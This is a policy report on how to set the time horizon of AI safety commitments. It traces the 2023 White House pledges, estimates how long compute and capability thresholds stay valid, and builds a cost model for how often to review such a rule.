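# Choosing the time horizon of AI safety commitments and the cost of getting it wrong

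## What the time horizon of a safety commitment is

An AI safety commitment is a promise or legal duty meant to limit the harm AI systems can do. For example, a company may pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or a legislature may require developers to report serious accidents. A commitment's time horizon is the period, or the range of future AI systems, for which it is meant to hold. Whoever writes the commitment may choose the horizon deliberately or leave it implied by the wording. The commitment may cover only a company's next model, or the next three years, or it may state no period.

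The time horizon of a safety commitment usually has several parts: when the commitment starts, which systems it covers, when it is checked (if ever), when it ends (if ever), and how long it takes to correct once it has gone wrong. A drafter can make some of these periods short and others long in the same document. The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies gave the White House in July 2023 are a useful example because they combine different time horizons in only three pages.

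### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as new ones are released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the company released it in March 2023, but later models are far more capable. A model generation is one step in a developer's series of major models. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers now often take only months to reach the next generation, so a horizon of "one generation" covers much less time than it used to.

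A compute threshold is a number of training operations (the additions and multiplications a computer performs while a model learns) above which a rule applies to a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses 10^26. Compute thresholds are convenient because a developer can count operations before testing the finished model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a less accurate one as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute.

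An if-then commitment ties a duty to a capability instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. In his example, the capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Until it can meet both conditions, it should not deploy or store the model.

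An event trigger is a stated event that creates a duty whenever it occurs. Because the commitment contains no forecast, people who expect a dangerous model next year and people who never expect one can both sign it. Timing still matters for testing, because a developer that tests too rarely can miss the event, and the most informative tests are slow and expensive. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests show the dangerous capability is near, not only once it is clearly present.

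### Five clocks in one document

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for faults by attacking them ("red-teaming"), guard unreleased weights, mark AI-made images and sound, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

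| Clock | Meaning | Setting in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | The day on which an obligation begins to apply | Immediately |
| Coverage | The systems and capabilities for which the commitment contains something definite | For five of the eight, only generative models beyond the frontier of the moment |
| Review date | The day by which someone must check whether the commitment still fits, without its lapsing | None |
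| Expiry date | The day on which a rule lapses unless someone renews it | No day; the pledges last until regulations on substantially the same issues are in force |
| Revision lag | The time between a rule ceasing to fit the facts and a corrected rule being in force | No procedure for revision |

The companies took on their duties at once, but five of the eight commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the White House said included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. These five therefore covered no model on the market that day, only products the companies had not yet released. The other three commitments (on sharing information, researching societal risks, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change) have no such limit and could begin in full. The pledge on marking images and sound has no fixed start date, because it covers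 only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a marking system, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

How far ahead the commitments reach depends on the word "current". If it means the frontier of July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and nearly every new general-purpose model will eventually exceed it. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, those five commitments cover only models that beat all their rivals, and a company that always comes second has no obligations under them. Within days, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published a third, perhaps loose, reading in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), which says the pledges cover only the next generation of generative models. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* rightly singles out the explicit focus on frontier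 models as the notable thing about the announcement, but the announcement gave no test or compute threshold for deciding which models were "more powerful".

The expiry clause is longer, and vague in a different way. The companies "intend" the pledges to last until regulation replaces them. Tying expiry to an event rather than a date is reasonable, but the clause does not specify whose regulations count, how many of the eight subjects they must cover, or who should announce that the event has happened.

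Revision lag is the one clock that a drafter cannot set in advance, because it depends on who has the power to amend the commitment and how soon they notice a fault. On 24 July 2023, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the White House pledges left out any new system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, records that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Models already released were still excluded. The change matters most for a company well behind the leaders, which might have built models for years without producing one covered by the July wording. Under the September wording, the next model to surpass its own best is covered. The lag for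 that fault was therefore about two months, which is very quick by the standards of legislation, though it is unclear whether the White House was responding to the criticism.

### What became of the July 2023 commitments

Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Wang and colleagues then scored all sixteen companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024, splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average company met just over half of these. OpenAI met 25 and Apple met four, and eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, because a zero means that the researchers found no public proof. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this scored the same as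 one that left them unguarded.

Wang and colleagues partly blame the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did. One of their suggestions is that companies report on each commitment six months after signing. This would check compliance and not strictly review the commitments themselves, but it would have created an occasion to ask whether they still fitted. The 2023 text provides no such occasion. An earlier article, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also found shortfalls, though several people told the publication that the pledges were still a good first step, quicker and more flexible than a law.

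Nobody formally ended the AI companies' White House pledges of July 2023. The pledges rested on the companies' own word and survived President Trump's decision in January 2025 to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, but they received little attention afterwards. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its website. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A page that Anthropic updated in July 2026 matches each of its safety practices to the voluntary pledges behind it, including a G7 code of conduct and a set of commitments from a summit in Seoul, but the White House pledges do not appear in those pairings.

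The event that was to end the pledges has not happened at the federal level. Newsday reported that an executive order of June 2026 gives the government 30 days to review a new AI system, but only if the developer chooses to take part. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse over legislation. California's SB 53 is binding law, and the framework Anthropic published to comply with it covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents, which overlaps with part of the 2023 list. It is unclear whether one state's law on some of the subjects is "substantially the same". The pledges are probably still in force on paper, but with little practical effect on anybody.

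In September 2026 the White House obtained new commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The Biden White House expressed a similar hope more urgently in 2023, when it called its own pledges only a first step towards binding obligations. Because the new accord is a pledge and not a regulation, it does not trigger the expiry clause in the 2023 pledges.

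### The gap, the obsolete rule and the late start

A coverage gap is a period in which a risk exists and no commitment addresses it. An obsolete rule is one still in force after the facts it was based on have changed. Short horizons often cause gaps, and long horizons often cause obsolete rules. For example, a pledge that lapses before its successor is ready leaves a gap, and a rule that cannot be amended for ten years will probably become obsolete in that time.

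The July 2023 scope clause shows why the assumption needs care, because the clause can cover too little or too much without any change in how long the pledges last. If the frontier moves with each release, a model that matches the leader without beating it is not covered, however dangerous it is. A commitment can have this gap from its first day and still be formally in force more than three years later. If the frontier is instead fixed at GPT-4, the rule is obsolete by late 2026, because it covers modest models that add no risk beyond that of models already on sale. Their makers are then committed to outside testing for biological and cyber dangers that a drafter in 2023 had reserved for the most powerful systems in existence.

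A start date that is too late does the same damage as a coverage gap until the date arrives, but the drafter may already have chosen the right systems and duties and need only set an earlier date, or set one if there is none. Under the 2026 accord, for example, the six companies had agreed to use outside auditors but for nine weeks had no date for hiring them. In early December they accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is still no date by which the auditors must finish.

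### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Careful drafting would fix some of these faults, but others come from a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. Later the effects are plain, but so many people, firms and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, whose members thought the gravest problem was dust from untarred roads because that was the harm they could see.

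Under this dilemma, both acting early and waiting carry risks for someone choosing a horizon. A drafter who fixes detailed duties early and for a long period does so before the technology has taken shape, and will probably end up with an obsolete rule. A drafter who waits for evidence risks a coverage gap and a start date that comes after the industry has become hard to change. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse when they turn out wrong, which in this report's terms means keeping the revision lag short.

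Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns knowledge and leverage, the pacing problem concerns speed. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, named it in a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant divides the problem into two parts. Many laws assume that technology is static, so they go out of date as it changes, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting them. Either part alone would lengthen the revision lag. A regulator could understand a new model perfectly and still face the pacing problem if correcting a rule takes three years and a model generation takes six months.

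Proposals can go out of date in the same way before anyone enacts them. According to Duball, when the companies signed the September 2026 accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in a report by the House's AI task force. That report had come out less than two years earlier, in December 2024.

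## Estimating how long a commitment's assumptions will hold

According to Johnson, the work of the House AI task force went out of date in less than two years. A drafter can try to estimate in advance how long a commitment will stay current. The drafter first lists the facts that must stay true for the commitment to make sense, then estimates how long each will stay true. These facts usually concern what models can do, what training costs, who builds the models, and which tests and standards exist.

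Suppose a law requires an outside laboratory to run a named biology test on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law works as intended only while four assumptions all hold: models trained with less compute cannot help anyone make a weapon, only a few companies can afford training on that scale, the laboratory has enough staff to test all of those companies' models, and the test still distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. If each assumption has an 80% chance of lasting two years, and they are independent, the chance that all four last is 0.8^4, or 41%. They are probably not independent, because the same technical progress would undermine several at once, so the true chance is likely higher, but it cannot exceed 80%.

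### How long a threshold stays ahead of the frontier

Compute thresholds are the easiest case because the assumption is a number. Suppose a threshold is R times the compute used in today's largest training run, and the largest run's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The largest run reaches the threshold after t years, when g^t = R, so t = ln R / ln g. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold margin lasts about 1.5 years.

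The research group Epoch AI now estimates slightly faster growth. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At the fivefold rate, a tenfold margin lasts 1.4 years.

Growth in training compute could slow soon. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects the runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also increased their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI notes that once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more on total chip production.

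| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | Basis | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | Top of Epoch AI's interval | 1.3 years |
| 5× | Trend since 2020 | 1.4 years |
| 4× | Bottom of the interval | 1.7 years |
| 3.6× | Trend since 2020, but with runs no longer getting longer | 1.8 years |
| 2.5× | Growth only as fast as the computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 years |

Estimates of how long a commitment's assumptions will hold vary less than one might fear. Even a severe slowdown adds only about a year, and raising the margin from tenfold to a hundredfold doubles how long it lasts.

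The starting point F is less certain than the growth rate. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. At fivefold growth, an error of that size moves the date by about six months in either direction.

The gap may be larger now. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, a year-old model that used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend had continued, someone would have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations by then. Either a developer did so without disclosing it, or growth had stalled. A new threshold of 10^28 would have lasted about 1.9 years from that month if Grok 4 was still the largest run, and about ten months if undisclosed runs had kept up with the trend.

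An earlier Epoch AI projection is a fair test of the method, and it was close enough for setting a date in a law. It assumed fourfold growth and projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the first known model to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025.

### How a capability slips below the threshold

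The same threshold can also become too high, because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute that a given capability needs. A model below the threshold can eventually do what only models above it could do before. If the required compute falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that now needs M times the threshold will fall below it after ln M / ln k years.

Nobody knows e well, but several estimates cluster around three. *The Price of Progress (2025)* estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* collects similar figures, including a halving of the required pretraining compute every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold a year. But these estimates mostly miss gains from the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come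 from. A newsletter post from Epoch AI tries to include those gains and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

The table applies these rates to Grok 4's capabilities at its release in July 2025, assuming they required 5 × 10^26 operations of compute at that time.

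| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it slips below 10^26 (California's SB 53) | Time until it slips below 10^25 (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10× | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 50× | 5 months | 1 year |

At the tenfold rate, a developer could have matched Grok 4 by spring 2026 without reaching California's threshold. At the threefold rate, this becomes possible around the end of 2026.

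The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. This is the right quantity for setting a threshold, because the worry is that others will reproduce a known danger with little compute. However, the figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels, so it is better used as an upper bound than for planning.

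Researchers also disagree about what drives the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: a switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, e depends on compute growth, so a slowdown in compute growth would slow the efficiency gains too, and both kinds of margin would last longer. But the experiments used small models, and the conclusion requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter also notes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger scale would.

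Falling compute needs also undermine assumptions about who can build a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* gives an example in which training efficiency triples each year, so a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. An inspector who watches only the largest data centers would miss it. Chip performance per dollar is also rising 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Together with a threefold efficiency gain, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability about 4.5-fold a year, so a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about three years. But the cost of training at the frontier is rising 3.5-fold a year. The best model may therefore remain affordable to only a few companies for a long time, even if many more can afford a model with a particular dangerous capability within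 one term of a legislature.

### How many models a threshold catches

A regulator's workload depends on the number of models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number to 2028. They projected the world's AI compute, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023. They also estimated how many new models each year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, which is how a threshold that moves with the frontier might work. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

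| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

These forecasts also suggest how long a threshold will stay practical. If an agency has the staff to supervise 50 models, a 10^26 threshold will cover no more than it can handle until about the start of 2028. A 10^25 threshold probably passed that limit around the beginning of 2026.

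Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast is similar, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from 10 under its pessimistic scenario for AI investment to 80 under its optimistic one. The agreement gives less support than two independent forecasts would, because both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database. Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted it to data from those years.

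Actual counts are consistent with the forecasts so far, but they run only through mid-2025. Four models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33, and another 22 might qualify. A law might also count modified versions of a model separately, which neither forecast does.

Crowding suggests a higher threshold, and some regulators have the legal power to set one. But raising the threshold lets capabilities drop out of coverage sooner. This is clearest when the threshold rises with the frontier. It then rises fivefold a year while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three to ten, so relative to that compute the threshold rises 15- to 50-fold a year. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, a capability at today's frontier drops out of coverage in about ten months (ln 10 / ln 15 years) at the lower efficiency rate and seven months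 at the higher one. Under a fixed threshold with the same starting point, it would take one to two years. A moving threshold therefore suits a commitment about whatever is newest and least understood, but not one about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, which is just as serious when a model trained with less compute can provide it.

### How fast capabilities have moved

A commitment that refers to AI models' abilities needs a direct measure of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR calls this measure a "time horizon", but this section uses "task length" to avoid confusion with the time horizon of a commitment. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals and AI models attempt the same software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR then fits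 a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a human needs, and finds the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the length of tasks models can do had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. An assumption that models cannot do tasks ten times longer than today's limit would hold for 21 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

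Such a calculation is less precise than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A drafter can therefore trust the rate of growth more than the starting point, as with compute.

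Assumptions about the tests can also fail quickly. METR released its enlarged set of tasks at the end of January 2026. By 8 May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the set had too few tasks that hard. The assumption that this test could measure the best models had lasted just over three months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The assumption that people must still design the tests is therefore safer, for now,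 than assumptions about what models can do in code or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

An estimate based on past progress can be wrong if the rate of progress changes. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. A drafter who relied on the old rate in the summer of 2024, and allowed for 12 points of progress, would have expected the commitment to last two years, but it would have lasted about ten months.

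The pace may have changed again. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main result, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace doubles, assumptions that depend on capability hold for half as long. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but leaving the faster rate out of the range would still be imprudent.

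### How earlier forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

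Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued.

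Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median answer was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%) and fairly close on most of the other tests. The clear miss was on Cybench, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Cybench tests hacking skill, which a safety commitment might well have depended on.

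Forecasters do not all err in the same direction. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, events moved faster than they have in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and later at about 75%. A drafter who took dates from the scenario would have seen assumptions last a third to a half longer than planned. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

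Choosing the right kind of forecaster is not a reliable remedy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament did equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It seems better to calculate each shelf life twice, once at the long-run rate and once at the recent one, and to keep both answers rather than repeat Todd's mistake of averaging them.

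Political assumptions can't be estimated this way, because a legislature's willingness to act has no growth rate. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's older scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical forecasts held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The White House pledges of July 2023 depended on the political assumption that regulation would replace them, which has proved the weakest part of their design.

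### Which AI timeline to plan for

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level, such as doing all AI research without human help. People disagree widely about the dates and revise their own estimates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" after the Anthropic assessment. He updated less on whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of compute might still hold it back.

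People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about which timeline to plan for. The simplest argument for planning for a short one is that the work must happen now if powerful AI is near, while most of it can wait if powerful AI is far off. Fewer people will have had time to act in a short timeline, so each contribution counts for more. The systems would also resemble today's, which makes it easier to write rules that fit them.

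The case for planning around long timelines also rests on influence. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more power later. A future government may be more receptive than the present one. Some measures cannot be rushed because their steps must happen in order. For example, states negotiate a treaty, then ratify it, then build the means to verify it. Work on measures that take ten years to build should therefore not be put off.

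Both sides multiply the probability of a timeline by the influence they would have in it. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 30% chance and long ones 70%. Planning for short timelines is still better if their effort would achieve more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much there. The result depends mostly on the estimate of influence, which has the least evidence behind it.

People who agree on timelines can also choose opposite plans because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely may expect most of the remaining risk to come from unusually short timelines, when nobody is ready, and so focus on those. Someone who thinks it very likely may see little hope in those short timelines and work on longer ones, where there is still a chance of success.

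A third position is to prefer measures that help no matter when powerful AI arrives. Independent testing organizations, better security for model weights and closer monitoring of AI's economic effects would be useful in 2030 or 2040. But these measures may be far too weak if powerful AI arrives within a year or two. Stronger action also has a drawback, because people who warn of an imminent danger that doesn't appear will be taken less seriously the next time.

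The third position is a sensible minimum for a commitment but not a complete answer. A drafter has more freedom than someone choosing a career, since one document can contain duties with different dates. Testing and security duties can begin at once because they are worth having on any timeline. Work with a long lead time, such as training inspectors or agreeing on a measurement standard, should also begin at once because its benefit comes late. The choice of timeline matters most for burdensome duties that make sense only if powerful AI is near, such as a halt to training. An if-then commitment avoids part of that choice by tying the duty to a test result, provided the test still works when the result is needed.

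## Weighing a horizon that is too short against one that is too long

How often to revisit a commitment depends on how long its assumptions are expected to last and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A horizon that is too short takes up time in reviews and risks a gap in coverage, while one that is too long leaves an obsolete rule in force. A small model can put both mistakes on one scale. Its numbers are invented for illustration, but the tradeoff it shows also applies to real rules.

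### A cost model for the review interval

Suppose an authority reviews a rule every T years. Each review costs K and corrects whatever is wrong with the rule. Changes that make the rule obsolete occur at random, λ times a year on average. An obsolete rule does h in harm for each year it stays in force, counting both needless burdens and dangers it no longer prevents.

Reviews cost K/T a year. A change is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average the rule stays obsolete for half an interval, T/2, before the next review. With λ changes a year, obsolescence costs about λhT/2 a year, and the total is

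C(T) = K/T + λhT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the derivative, −K/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T* = √(2K/(λh)).

Suppose a review costs 1 unit (K = 1), a year under an obsolete rule costs 8 (h = 8), and a disruptive change comes once every four years on average (λ = 0.25). The best interval, T*, is then √(2/2), or one year, and the total cost is 2 units a year, half from reviews and half from obsolescence. If changes come four times as often, the best interval halves to six months and the total cost doubles to 4 units a year.

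The simple formula holds when λT is well below 1, so that two changes rarely fall in the same interval. It counts harm from every change, although a second change does no further harm to a rule that is already obsolete. The exact share of time under an obsolete rule is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). With the starting numbers, this is 11.5%, close enough to the simple formula's 12.5%. If changes are four times as frequent, the exact best interval is a little over seven months, instead of the six months the simple formula gives.

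The advice reverses at very high rates of change. A corrected rule stays correct for 1/λ years on average, so a review can save at most h/λ. If K is larger than that, no review is worthwhile. With K = 1 and h = 8, this happens when there are more than eight changes a year. A drafter in that position needs a rule that depends on fewer facts.

Moderate errors in T raise the cost only modestly. With the starting numbers, reviewing every six months or every two years raises the annual cost by 25%, from 2 to 2.5. (The exact calculation gives a somewhat smaller increase for the longer interval.) Because the best interval depends on the square root of λ, a drafter who misjudges the rate of change by a factor of four misses the best interval by only a factor of two. This is reassuring because estimates of AI progress vary so widely.

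*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026), written for companies that use AI, proposes an alternative to the square-root formula. It makes the review interval inversely proportional to the product of the rate of change and scores for how much the changes matter, how much depends on the rule under review and how uncertain that rule's meaning is. A fourfold rise in the rate then cuts the interval to a quarter. In the cost model, that would mean reviews every three months at a total cost of 5 a year, against 4 for reviews every six months. The results differ because Sarker's formula includes the cost of reviewing only through a constant that the user must calibrate. Sarker describes the framework as conceptual and has not tested it in the field.

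### Slow correction and the price of expiry

So far we have assumed that a correct rule replaces the obsolete one on the day of the review. In practice, someone has to draft the correction, consult on it and enact it. If that takes another 1.5 years, each change costs an extra 1.5 × 8 = 12. With one change every four years, the delay adds about 3 a year, which is more than the 2 a year that the whole review cycle costs.

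The best review interval is still one year, since the extra 3 does not depend on T. Reviewing twice as often would raise the total from 5 to 5.5, while making the correction six months faster would lower it to 4. An authority with money for only one improvement should now spend it on a faster way to amend the rule. The White House needed about two months to change the scope of its voluntary commitments in 2023, and a delay of that length would add only 0.3 a year here.

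An expiry date adds the risk of a period with no rule. Suppose the rule expires at the end of each interval, and there is a 30% chance that renewal comes half a year late. If having no rule causes a loss of 10 a year, each cycle carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 on top of the review itself. This raises K from 1 to 2.5, and T* from one year to about 1.6. Even at that longer interval, the total is 3.2 a year instead of 2.

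On these numbers, a review date is better than an expiry date as long as officials complete at least about 55% of their annual reviews. This assumes that skipping a review saves the effort of doing it but leaves the rule unchanged. The case for expiry therefore depends on a judgment about whether officials would otherwise do the reviews, and on how often legislatures actually let useful laws lapse.

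### What the cost model leaves out

The hardest number to estimate is h. A drafter will probably base it on ordinary costs, such as wasted tests and pointless paperwork. But suppose an obsolete rule also brings a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing 1,000. That adds 10 a year, more than all the ordinary costs together, and shortens the best interval from twelve months to eight. Nobody can confidently estimate such a small chance of an unprecedented disaster, so T* is less precise than it looks.

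The assumption that changes arrive at random is also a simplification. The timing of some changes is fairly predictable, such as when training runs will pass a compute threshold, and a drafter can set a review for just before such a change instead of spacing reviews evenly.

The model also assumes that each review improves the rule. Companies may instead lobby to weaken it, or learn to comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates markets under several regulators, one of which uses machine learning to adjust its rules as firms adapt. The paper reports less consumer harm under this regulator than under fixed, computable rules, but also the most frequent rule changes of any regulator in the simulation. It attributes these changes to the regulator's design, because its goals did not fully include stability, and does not conclude that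 learning regulators are bound to be unstable. Still, every change obliges companies to retrain staff and rebuild systems, and K should include that expense.

Two larger omissions can overturn the result. The companies in the model do not look ahead, and all its harms stop as soon as someone corrects the rule.

### Why companies must expect a rule to last

Many safety measures take years to build. A company will pay for such a measure early only if it expects the rule requiring it to still be in force when the measure is ready. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how even a well-meaning and well-informed government can destroy that expectation.

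Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and if it could be trusted never to build levees, nobody would. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, yet the outcome is worse than if the government had committed in advance to building no levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government removed patent protection for that reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

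Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a future action that will no longer be best when its date arrives. In a two-period version, let x₁ be what people do now, π₂ the policy later, and S the welfare of society. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes considers only its effects from then on. It ignores how the expectation of π₂ shaped x₁, an effect captured by the term (∂x₁/∂π₂) × (the total effect of x₁ on S). The policy it chooses then matches the one it would have planned in advance only if that term is zero. The problem can arise even if people foresee policy only partially.

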